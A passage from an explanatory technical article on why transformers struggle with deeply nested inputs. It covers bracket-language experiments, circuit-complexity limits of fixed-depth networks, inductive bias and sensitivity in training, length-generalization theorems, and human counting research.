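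Repetition alone was not enough. When He kept the rounds but removed the division into locating and replacing, accuracy fell to zero by depth eight. The full method also builds in much of the procedure, since He chose how to divide the problem and trained each network on its own part. It therefore shows that small networks can handle the individual steps fairly well, but not whether they could learn the whole procedure from formulas and answers.

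### Large pretrained models

The networks described so far were small and trained on a single task or a few related ones. Large language models are trained on far more text, including code and mathematics. Researchers usually do not know how deeply nested those training examples were, so they cannot tell from a failure at a given depth whether the model was trained on examples that deep.

*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* also tested general-purpose language models. They struggled with highly nested formulas even when they were trained further on the task, wrote a chain of thought, or reviewed their own answers. Small early errors carried through to the final answer. Both these models and those trained from scratch were more accurate on deep formulas when the system worked through each formula's tree piece by piece, but they still made errors.

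Schulz and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to GPT-5.1 Instant, a version of an OpenAI model that answers quickly. It solved all five long, flat expressions but only two of the five nested seven levels deep, even though the flat ones contained more terms. This matches the pattern in their small transformer, but ten problems are too few to establish it. If both kinds were equally hard, a model that solved seven of the ten would get all five flat ones right about one time in twelve. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which works for longer before it answers, solved every problem within three to four minutes. It may have used a written chain of thought, a calculator or both.

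*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* provides better evidence, using nested function calls with 200 test questions at each depth. The eleven models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and could write at most eight tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps. Seven could handle only one level of nesting with at least 80% accuracy, three could handle two, and the best, Qwen2.5 32B, could handle three. The researchers also tried listing the whole chain of functions in the prompt, so the models no longer had to work out which function calls which. Averaged over depths, this changed accuracy by at most nine percentage points, so finding the chain was probably not the main difficulty.

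## What a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass

In the bracket-matching experiment, even two-layer networks handled nine levels of nesting. Many explanations of failures on deep inputs nevertheless start from the number of layers, with an argument like this:

1. The developer fixes the number of layers before training, and every input goes through the same ones.
2. Each layer adds only a limited number of successive steps.
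3. Some tasks need more successive steps as their inputs grow.
4. For any given network, some inputs to these tasks are therefore out of reach in a single pass.

A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a model can perform in sequence, but the work within each layer still grows with the input. On an input of n tokens, attention compares up to n² pairs of positions in each layer. It makes these comparisons in parallel, so no position can use what another position computes in the same layer. A step that depends on an earlier result from elsewhere in the input has to happen in a later layer.

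It is much harder to prove that a task needs more successive steps as inputs grow, because the steps a person takes may not be necessary. People add binary numbers from right to left and carry as they go, so they take a million steps to add a million columns. A machine can work out all the carries at once, because a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. In 0111 + 0001, the leftmost column receives a carry because the rightmost has two 1s and each of the two columns between them has one. To prove that a task needs many successive steps, a theorist must rule out every method that takes fewer, including those nobody has thought of.

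### Removing brackets in rounds, or counting them

A network can check whether the brackets in a string such as `(())(()())` are balanced by repeatedly removing the innermost pairs. In each round, it finds every opening bracket whose next remaining neighbour is a closing bracket and removes both.

| Round | String at the start | Pairs removed | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(())(()())` | 3 | `()()` |
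| 2 | `()()` | 2 | empty |

The string is correct if nothing remains. The number of rounds equals the nesting depth, however long the string is. A thousand copies of `()` in a row disappear in the first round, but seven nested pairs take seven rounds. If each round takes one layer, the number of layers in a network that uses this method limits the nesting depth it can handle. A six-layer network would stop with one `()` left from the seven nested pairs.

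Counting avoids the limit. The two-layer checker by Yang and colleagues counts by taking running averages of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Altabaa and colleagues describe how to make attention average evenly by setting all queries and keys to zero, which gives every position the same score and therefore the same weight.

| Symbol | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
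|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 0 |

No average is negative and the last is zero, so the string is correct. One layer computes all ten averages at the same time. Deeper nesting does not require more layers, even with a thousand brackets open at once.

Longer strings do require more precise numbers. If a string of 1,001 symbols has one bracket too many, its final average is 1/1,001. A network that rounds to the nearest 1/256 would treat this as zero and accept the string. The number of binary digits must grow with the logarithm of the length, to about ten for a thousand symbols and twenty for a million. Yang and colleagues let numerical precision depend on the length of the input in their constructions.

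With two kinds of bracket, one count over both kinds is enough to find each closing bracket's partner by its level. In `([)]`, the round closing bracket closes level two, but the most recent opening bracket at that level is square, so the string is invalid. The network can make this comparison for all closing brackets at once, so Dyck-2 doesn't need a separate step for each level either.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

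Theorists study what a fixed number of layers can do by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires without loops, where each gate turns several bits into one. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each input length has its own circuit. In all the classes below, size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³.

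AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates, where an "and" or "or" gate may have any number of inputs. Binary addition is in AC0 because a few layers of these gates can compute the carries. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot decide whether most of their input bits are 1.

TC0 also has fixed depth but adds threshold gates. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) define these as gates that output 1 when

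w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t,

where the x's are the input bits, the w's are weights and t is the threshold. With all weights equal to 1, a threshold gate tests whether at least t of its inputs are 1. This is enough to check Dyck-1. Let 1 stand for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. For each k, one gate tests whether at least half of the first k symbols are opening brackets, and one more gate tests whether at most half of the whole string is. An "and" gate then combines the results. For `(())(()())` this takes twelve gates in two layers, and a longer string needs more gates but no more layers.

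Some tasks are in TC0 but not in AC0 because they require counting. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) proves that one version of a puzzle from a game is such a task. The puzzle depends mainly on whether one count is at least twice another.

NC1 circuits use "and" and "or" gates with only two inputs each, but their depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the length therefore adds a fixed number of layers. These circuits can count, so NC1 contains everything in TC0.

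| Class | Gates | Depth | A task in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | and, or, not | Fixed | Matching brackets up to a set depth |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates | Fixed | Matching brackets at any depth |
| NC1 | and, or (two inputs each), not | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Evaluating any Boolean formula |

### Where transformers fit

The results for transformers depend on what theorists assume about attention and precision. One simple assumption is unique hard attention, in which each attention head copies the value from exactly one position. Such a network cannot average over the whole input, so it cannot count brackets as described above. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, self-attention models with a fixed number of layers cannot handle some nested languages. Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in 2022 that AC0 circuits can simulate any transformer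 with unique hard attention in which each position can attend to positions on both sides. AC0 circuits cannot recognise unbounded Dyck-1 or Dyck-2, so these transformers cannot either.

In 2021, Yao and colleagues proved that self-attention networks can recognise and generate Dyck languages with limited depth. Boman points out that this does not contradict Hahn, because the two results concern different conditions. With two kinds of bracket and at most six open at once, a stack has only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 possible states, including the empty one, so a checker with a fixed, finite memory can track them. The number of states becomes unlimited if there is no limit on depth.

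Real transformers use soft attention, which can average. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith showed in 2022 that averaging over the highest-scoring positions lets a transformer decide whether most input bits are 1, and that TC0 circuits can simulate such transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal later extended the simulation result to ordinary soft attention. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) summarises this result for numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. The proof works because a layer computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in fixed depth.

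According to a 2025 result that Altabaa and colleagues cite, even transformers with soft attention are limited to AC0 if their precision stays the same for all input lengths. The rounding problem in the bracket counter illustrates why. The proofs also have to limit the size of the vectors, because otherwise a transformer could gather the entire input at one position, where the small network could compute the rest.

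These results only set upper limits, and transformers with fixed precision cannot do everything in TC0. A later result by Merrill and Sabharwal, described in *Looped Transformers* (2026), applies under more generous conditions: attention averages over the highest-scoring positions, precision grows with the input, and the input may include extra blank tokens as working space. Under these conditions, transformers with a fixed number of layers can recognise exactly the languages in TC0, so one of them can recognise Dyck-2 at every nesting depth. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, they can recognise everything in NC1 and possibly more.

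### Matching is easier than evaluating

To match brackets, a network only needs to know where they are. To evaluate a formula, it also needs the values of the inner operations, which it can't get by counting brackets. The fixed-layer argument therefore fails for matching but may hold for evaluation.

Evaluation doesn't require one round per level, however. In `not (A and not (B or not C))`, the inner part is `(B or not C)`. A solver can evaluate the outer part twice, once on the assumption that the inner part is true and once on the assumption that it is false, while it evaluates the inner part itself. With A and C true and B false, the results are:

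- If the inner part is true, the formula is true.
- If the inner part is false, the formula is false.
- The inner part is false.

The formula is therefore false. In a larger formula, the solver can cut each part again in the same way. If the cuts are chosen well, each part has at most about two-thirds of the operators of the part it came from. Even if every operator is inside the one before, about 17 rounds are enough for a thousand operators and about 34 for a million, which is why evaluation is in NC1.

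Some deep formulas are easier still. The example above is a chain, in which no operator has more than one other operation as a direct input. Once the values of A, B and C are known, each operator keeps the value from inside it, flips it, sets it to true or sets it to false. A solver can get the answer by finding the outermost operator that sets the value and counting the flips outside it. In the example, no operator sets the value, so the three `not`s flip C from true to false. Threshold circuits can do this in fixed depth for chains of any length.

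No one knows a fixed-depth method for evaluating formulas in general, where both inputs of an operator may themselves be long formulas. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that this task is NC1-complete, which means that a simple translation turns every other task in NC1 into formula evaluation. If TC0 circuits could evaluate all formulas, they could therefore do everything in NC1. So unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class, neither TC0 circuits nor a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can evaluate all formulas.

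A task can be equally hard without any nesting. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives the example of combining a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, which David Barrington proved NC1-complete in 1989. This is like following a long, flat list of instructions for reordering five cups in a row. The order of the instructions matters, so a solver cannot simply count how often each one occurs. Since Dyck-2 is in TC0 even with unlimited nesting, and the cup task is outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ, nesting depth is a poor guide to whether a task is beyond a fixed number of layers.

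### The unproved step

Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but no one has proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls the separation of fixed-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits a fundamental open problem. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed TC0 versus NC1 as open when its author checked on August 10, 2026.

The known lower bounds on circuit size are far too weak to prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. A threshold circuit with d layers that decides whether the number of 1s in its input is odd needs at least about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires, where c is about 2.41. For a million input bits and five layers, that is roughly 1.2 million wires, ignoring constant factors. TC0 allows any polynomial number of wires, such as n³, which would be 10¹⁸ for the same input. According to *TC0 wires*, a bound of the same form for every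 c above 1, for some NC1-complete task, would prove that the classes differ.

As of April 2026, no one had proved that NEXP contains a problem outside TC0, and Chen and colleagues described this as a big open problem. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It contains all of NC1 and vastly harder problems, so this statement is even weaker than the claim that NC1 contains a problem outside TC0.

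The claim that fixed-layer transformers cannot evaluate all Boolean formulas still depends on a conjecture, even though AI systems have since proved major results in complexity theory. The most important of these is VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of circuits that add and multiply numbers. Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of it in November 2026, but Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

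### Failures at five or six levels

A serious objection to using these theorems to explain actual errors is that they concern a single network that must handle inputs of every size, while the failures in earlier sections occurred on short inputs with two to eight levels. Altabaa and colleagues note that a large enough network may solve a task up to a fixed size by storing a table of answers. For example, a program could store the right answer for each of the about 17 million twelve-symbol strings made from two kinds of bracket. The theorems also do not give the input size at which a network with, say, six layers must begin to fail.

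Some failures occur on problems that a fixed number of layers can solve in theory. In He's experiments, a small GPT-2 did no better than guessing on Boolean formulas with seven operators and seven levels. A formula with as many levels as operators must be a chain, and a fixed-depth circuit can evaluate chains of any length. Once a prompt lists which functions `bell(4)` calls and in what order, the model only has to add a few numbers, which fixed-depth threshold circuits can also do. Language models still did badly when these lists were long. These networks may have had too few layers to carry out the computations, but the difference between TC0 and NC1 cannot explain their errors.

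The number of layers made no systematic difference in the bracket-matching experiments, which fits well with the theory that a fixed number of layers can be enough for any nesting depth. This suggests looking for the cause of the failures in training or numerical precision. As Boman notes, a trained network's failure does not by itself show that no network of the same design could solve the task.

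The theorems imply that if TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision will fail on some large formulas that branch. More training data could raise the size at which failures begin but could not remove them. Enough depth would remove them, and the depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so going from a thousand symbols to a million would roughly double the number of layers. Repeated layers or a chain of thought can also supply the extra steps.

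## Why training settles on rules that work only for common cases

A network with two layers can check brackets of one kind at any depth, yet trained networks with two or more layers often fail just beyond the depths in their training examples. Training adjusts parameters to lower the average loss, and very different rules can have the same average loss.

### Two rules that agree on every shallow string

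Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a short program that recognises balanced brackets nested at most four deep. It runs the usual bracket counter and accepts a string if the count meets three conditions:

1. It never falls below 0.
2. It never rises above 4.
3. It ends at 0.

Without the second condition, the program accepts balanced strings of any depth.

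| String | Depth | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| `(()` | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| `(((())))` | 4 | Accept | Accept |
| `((((()))))` | 5 | Reject | Accept |

The full rule and the rule capped at four levels disagree only on balanced strings with five or more levels, and the shortest of these has ten symbols. A network that learned the capped rule would therefore be right on all 1,022 strings of one to nine symbols. Both rules would have the same loss on those strings, however often training repeated them. Five-level examples would rule out a cap of four but not a cap of five. In general, a rule capped at the depth of the deepest training example fits the whole training set perfectly.

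The rule a network learns depends on its design, its random starting parameters, the order of the examples and the training settings. Researchers call the resulting preference for some rules over others an inductive bias.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, measured this preference in 270 small transformers. Each network learned to classify bracket strings from a million examples. Two rules fitted these examples equally well, because every string satisfied both or neither. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. The test strings, such as `())(()`, satisfied only the first rule.

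All the networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings like those in training, but they fell into distinct groups on the test strings. One group accepted almost all of them, as the counting rule does, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule does. A small third group classified strings only by whether the first symbol was an opening bracket. These networks cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to override it only on familiar inputs.

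One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Two- and three-layer networks learned either the nesting rule or the counting rule, depending on the training settings and the random starting parameters. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, favoured counting in three-layer networks and nesting in two-layer ones. So neither rule is simpler for every network.

The same split occurred in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. For "The dog has chased the cat that can swim", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules agreed in this way on every training sentence. They differ on "The dog that can swim has barked", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim has barked?" Some networks moved the first auxiliary and others moved the main clause's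 auxiliary, although all had perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences.

### How the amount of data affects the choice

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give a theory of which rule wins. It uses a quantity λ, the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters need to be set to keep the loss low. A rule with a low λ still works after many kinds of small parameter change. Suppose the right rule has an average loss lower than the shortcut's by ΔL, but a λ higher by Δλ. After n examples, Bayesian inference favours the right rule if

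n × ΔL − Δλ × log n

is positive, ignoring smaller terms. If no training example separates the rules, ΔL is zero and the shortcut wins. More examples of the same kind then only strengthen the preference for it.

Now suppose that the shortcut adds one unit of loss on each deep example and that Δλ is 10. If one example in 100 is deep, the right rule becomes favoured after about 9,100 examples. If one in 100,000 is deep, it takes about 17 million. Those sets contain roughly 90 and 170 deep examples, so in this calculation the number of deep examples matters far more than the size of the whole set.

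Networks are not trained by Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet treat the match between it and actual training as a hypothesis. They tested it on the bracket task from Li and colleagues by changing how often particular training strings appeared. They chose the strings whose frequency should, in theory, most affect the two rules' λ values. These strings were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Retraining on the new mix changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule.

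### Parity and sensitivity

For some tasks, training has trouble finding any rule that works. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even or odd. A task's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes parity, so its sensitivity on a 101-bit string is always 101. For strings of the same length, deciding whether most of the bits are 1 has an average sensitivity of only about 8, because a single flip matters only when the count is nearly tied. Reporting the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

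Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why high sensitivity makes learning difficult. Attention that averages over 1,000 bits gives 0.500 for a string with 500 ones and 0.501 for a string with 501, but parity requires opposite answers for the two, so the network has to magnify a tiny difference. It can do this through layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its entries and so greatly magnifies differences when the spread is close to zero. But this also magnifies the effect of small changes to the parameters.

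Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about networks that answer +1 or −1 and whose vectors are long compared with the number of layers. For long enough inputs, a tiny random change to the parameters alters the output by an average squared amount of at least about

s / n,

where s is the average sensitivity and n is the number of bits. For parity this is 1, as large as if the altered network answered 0 to everything. For majority it shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem sets no such limit. Good solutions for parity are therefore isolated, with a steep rise in loss around them. Training, which moves in small steps, is much less likely to reach an isolated point than a broad region of good solutions.

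Hahn and Rofin's experiments support this account. The loss around trained parity solutions became steeper as the inputs grew from 4 to 30 bits, while the loss around majority solutions was far less steep and its steepness barely changed. They also trained networks on random tasks with ten-bit inputs, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Over all 1,024 strings, the networks' answers were less sensitive than the true answers, and the difference was larger with fewer training examples. Where the examples didn't determine the answer, the networks tended to follow a smoother rule than the true one.

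Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at starting parameters. They prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function for which, on many long strings, changing any single bit makes little difference. Parity has no such strings, so random initialisation almost never produces it. Reporting the first bit has none either, yet transformers learn that task well at moderate lengths. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not by itself show that training will fail on short ones.

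The sensitivity argument applies to some nested tasks but not others. The formula `A xor (B xor (C xor D))`, where `xor` means that exactly one of its two inputs is true, is true when an odd number of the letters are true, so evaluating it is a parity task. Checking whether brackets balance, however, has low average sensitivity. Reversing any one bracket in a balanced string of 20 symbols breaks the balance, but balanced strings are so rare that the average sensitivity over all strings of that length is only about 0.64. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why networks fail at checking deep brackets.

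### Seven theories and three kinds of experiment

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learned. Six describe what a transformer can compute in one pass, and only the sensitivity theory is about learning. The table gives each theory's predictions for parity and for brackets nested without a depth limit.

| Theory | Main idea | Parity | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
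|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head selects one position | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth without counting gates | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| TC0 | Circuits of fixed depth with counting gates | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| C-RASP | Programs that count symbols up to each position | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Massively parallel computation (MPC) | Machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds | Easy | Easy | Easy |
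| Bounded attention prefix oracles (BAPO) | Little information passes from earlier to later parts of the input | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Sensitivity | Good solutions are isolated if most bits matter | Hard | – | – |

For brackets with limited depth, all six theories of computation predict that both languages are easy.

The first experiment tested whether a four-layer transformer could learn each task when the training and test inputs were the same size. Input sizes ranged from 8 to 256 bits for parity and from 8 to 256 bracket pairs for the Dyck languages. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 256 to 65,536 and trained five networks for each combination.

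The second experiment tested length generalization. The researchers trained networks on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They trained five networks for each of 27 designs, which combined three network sizes with nine ways of encoding position. The third experiment gave the tasks, at sizes up to 128, to five language models with reasoning switched off, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

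A task counted as solved if at least one network or model scored 90% or more at the largest size. In the second experiment, the same network also had to reach 90% at every smaller size. Parity scores were scaled so that guessing earned zero. In the bracket task, the network had to list, at every point in a balanced string, the symbols that could legally come next, and a single mistake made the whole string wrong. Altabaa and colleagues chose this version because it is hard to design unbalanced strings that a network cannot spot with a shortcut.

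| Task | Same size as training | Larger than training | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Dyck-1, up to four levels | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| Dyck-2, up to four levels | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| Dyck-1, any depth | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| Dyck-2, any depth | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In the parity experiments, the networks failed even on their own training data. There are only 256 strings of eight bits. In the runs with 65,536 examples, each string came up about 2,000 times during training, yet the networks were right on only 50–59% of the training examples. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain that, so Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is training and that the sensitivity theory probably comes closest to the cause. The failure also depends on how training is done, since Hahn and Rofin got some networks to learn parity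 on 25 bits.

When nesting depth was unlimited, the networks in the first experiment could handle strings of up to 64 pairs in both bracket languages, but not strings of 256. In the second experiment, one of the 135 networks trained on Dyck-1 reached 256 pairs. Random balanced strings typically have about nine levels of nesting at 32 pairs and about 27 at 256, so this network also generalized to deeper strings. Training can therefore find a solution that generalizes to both longer and deeper strings, though it rarely did in this experiment.

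### Encoding position

The successful Dyck-1 network had four layers, no positional encoding, and an extra token marking the start of the string. A transformer without positional encoding still has some information about order if each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. That is enough for the bracket counter, which works the same way at every position. Positional encodings give a network more ways to fit its training strings, including rules that depend on particular positions or distances and may fail on longer inputs.

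Removing position encodings does not solve the problem for every task. Fixed sine-wave encodings worked for looking up the symbol at a given position. Encodings of the distance between tokens worked for finding the previous occurrence of a symbol and reporting what came after it. No single encoding generalized on every task, and none of the seven theories explains which one will work.

### Predictions of "hard" and "easy"

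Predictions that a task is hard were more reliable than predictions that it is easy. In Altabaa and colleagues' results, summed over all theories and tasks, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions matched the first experiment, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" predictions. For length generalization, 27 of 34 "hard" predictions and 33 of 68 "easy" predictions matched. Part of the difference arises because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. In the first experiment 11 of 19 did, so always predicting "hard" would have been right 58% of the time.

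A theory can also correctly predict a failure but give the wrong explanation for it. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all class parity as hard because their models cannot compute it, but this does not explain why real transformers failed on eight bits, where a table of 256 answers would be enough. The gap between what a network can compute and what it learns is clearer in another task, checking whether a given connection appears in a list. Small transformers failed when training marked only their final answer as right or wrong. When the researchers put the question before the list and also supplied the right answer for every item in it, the networks learned the task at almost every size.

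Pretrained language models had different strengths from small transformers. At the largest size, they failed on majority and on looking up a symbol by position, which small transformers could learn, but they succeeded at finding a connection in a list. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks but still failed on brackets, probably because the answer format requires 257 separate lists for a string of 128 pairs. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well language models understand nesting, but they show that results from small networks may not carry over to large pretrained ones.

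### Good components that other components outweigh

A language model can give a wrong answer even when one of its components produces the right one. Rai and colleagues studied this in seven models, including the code model CodeLlama, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were unfinished lines such as `print(str(str(456`, which needs three closing brackets. Each model had to choose among the tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets. All seven always chose correctly when the line needed one or two. Most did badly with three or four, and GPT-2 XL scored 0% on both.

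A model's score for each token is the sum of contributions from many components, including attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. Rai and colleagues computed the scores each component would give on its own and checked how often the right token scored highest. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate for only one number of brackets, six for two numbers, and one for all four numbers. That last head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%.

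Most components were much less selective and raised the scores of both right and wrong tokens. Suppose one good head adds 2 points to the right token, while ten poor heads each add 0.3 points to the same wrong token. The wrong token wins 3 to 2. If the good head's contribution is doubled, the right token wins 4 to 3.

Rai and colleagues tried a remedy of this kind. They ranked the attention heads by reliability on training examples, then multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines that needed three or four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100%, except GPT-2 Small on lines that needed four brackets. Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general coding ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Llama 2's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%,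 and the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia changed by less than one percentage point.

This is good evidence that the models had some useful bracket information even when they made errors. It doesn't show that any head had learned to count brackets in general, because the prompts all followed one template and needed at most four closing brackets. A head could do well by recognising four familiar patterns. The method also needs reliable components to strengthen. When Rai and colleagues tried it on arithmetic, Pythia's accuracy at multiplication rose from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. The models are also small by current standards, and it is unclear how far the result applies to larger ones.

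### When length generalization is provable

Some proofs guarantee that a learner will eventually find the right rule, but they assume an idealized learner that sees every input up to a certain length, with the right answers, and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a C-RASP program can solve the task, such a learner generalizes to every length once the training inputs are long enough. The bracket counter is such a program, so the result covers Dyck-1. It does not cover parity or unlimited Dyck-2.

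A preference for shorter programs would favor the correct bracket rule of the two at the start of this section, the one without a cap, because it has one fewer condition. Ordinary training does not reliably find the shortest program, as the 134 unsuccessful Dyck-1 networks show.

The theorem also doesn't say how long the training inputs must be. Yang and colleagues proved that for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the rule. Their proof uses equations with whole-number solutions. For any such equation, they show how to write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different symbols solve the equation. Take

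x² − 61y² = 1,

with x and y both positive. Its smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation would reject every string shorter than almost two billion symbols, so on all of those it would agree with a program that rejects everything. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a solution at all. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient training length could be used to decide exactly that, so it cannot exist either.

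The examples needed have a bounded length for transformers that keep every number to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. Yang and colleagues show that this length can grow exponentially with the size of the rule, but no faster. These transformers are less powerful because they cannot compare counts of unlimited size. The results describe the worst case, and many rules need much shorter examples.

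### A few long examples or many short ones

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how to divide a limited amount of training text between more examples and longer ones. One of their tasks is to detect when all the letters of a 15-letter alphabet have appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so it takes on average about 335,000 strings, or 5 million letters, to find one that does. About 92% of random 75-letter strings contain the whole alphabet. Doubling the length to 150 letters raises this to nearly 100%, so extra length soon adds little.

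Their theorem describes the same pattern for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. With N training strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on longer strings is at most a constant divided by

N × a(K),

where a(K) is a lower bound on the chance that a random string of K symbols gets far enough to reveal everything the rule does. Below a certain length, a(K) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. Just above that length, a few extra symbols can replace an enormous number of examples. Once a(K) is close to 1, only more examples reduce the bound.

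Trained networks behaved similarly. Henry and colleagues tested them on strings five times as long as those in training, and networks trained on longer strings were often more accurate for the same total amount of training text. They counted only networks that fitted their training data perfectly, so the experiments don't show how often training failed. The theorem does not give realistic numbers for a particular network.

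A 2021 study of addition, cited by Yang and colleagues, fits this pattern. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain point, more training data made little difference.

### Adding deep examples to training

These results are about length, but a similar argument should apply to depth. A single five-level string rules out a cap of four levels, which no number of four-level strings can do. Random samples contain very few deep examples, so developers who want a system to handle deep inputs should generate such examples deliberately.

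Training on deep examples does not guarantee that a network will learn a rule that works at every depth. The bracket-matching networks handled brackets nested at most four levels deeper than those in their training examples, so it is safer to train on examples deeper than any the system will process in use than to rely on it to generalize to greater depths.

The rest of the training mix also matters, since extra nested examples made Wei's network much worse at long flat expressions. A good mix would vary length and depth separately, so that a network cannot use one as a sign of the other. It would also include incorrect strings that are almost correct, such as `((())))(()`, which has five brackets of each sort but closes one too early, or a deep string with two closing brackets of different kinds swapped. A string with one bracket missing or reversed is less useful, because a rule that only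 compares totals would also reject it.

A developer needs a reliable way to get the right answers to generate deep examples in bulk. Simple programs can compute the answers for brackets, arithmetic and Boolean formulas. For a contract whose exceptions have their own exceptions, people may have to work out each answer, and they are most likely to make mistakes on the deepest cases.

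## How people and models count

A bracket checker must track how many brackets are open, and people must also keep a running count when a group has more than about four things. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people do this. In their experiments, they distinguish answers people get at a glance from answers they get by following a procedure, a distinction that is also useful for models.

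### Subitizing, estimating and counting

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons threw handfuls of beans towards a small tray and judged at once how many had landed in it. He was always right with up to four beans, made a few errors with five, and was often wrong with six to sixteen.

Miller (1956) describes a more controlled experiment that Kaufman, Lord, Reese and Volkmann published in 1949. They flashed random patterns of 1 to more than 200 dots on a screen for a fifth of a second, and people reported how many they saw. Nobody made errors on patterns of up to five or six dots. Kaufman and colleagues called this ability subitizing and the rougher judgement of larger numbers estimating. Later studies usually put the limit of subitizing at three or four.

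If the dots stay on the screen, people can count them, and their response times show at what number of dots they start counting. *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?* (Trick and Pylyshyn, 1994) gives 40–100 milliseconds per item for small groups and 250–350 milliseconds per item for groups of more than four. A graph of response time against number therefore has a bend, which Trick (1996) calls an elbow, at three to five items for most adults. At these rates, twelve items take two to three seconds longer than four.

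To count, people have to move their attention from item to item. In 1976, Atkinson, Campbell and Francis made this difficult by using a flashgun to give participants an afterimage of a line of white disks. An afterimage moves with the eyes, so participants could not look from one disk to the next. They could see all the disks for at least ten seconds, but they consistently made errors with 5 to 12 disks and made none with four or fewer.

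Counting is a learned procedure. Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out its rules in 1978: each item gets exactly one number word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the total. The kind of item and the order in which a person counts the items don't matter. Children learn the procedure slowly, and those who know it still skip items or count them twice when a group is large or untidy.

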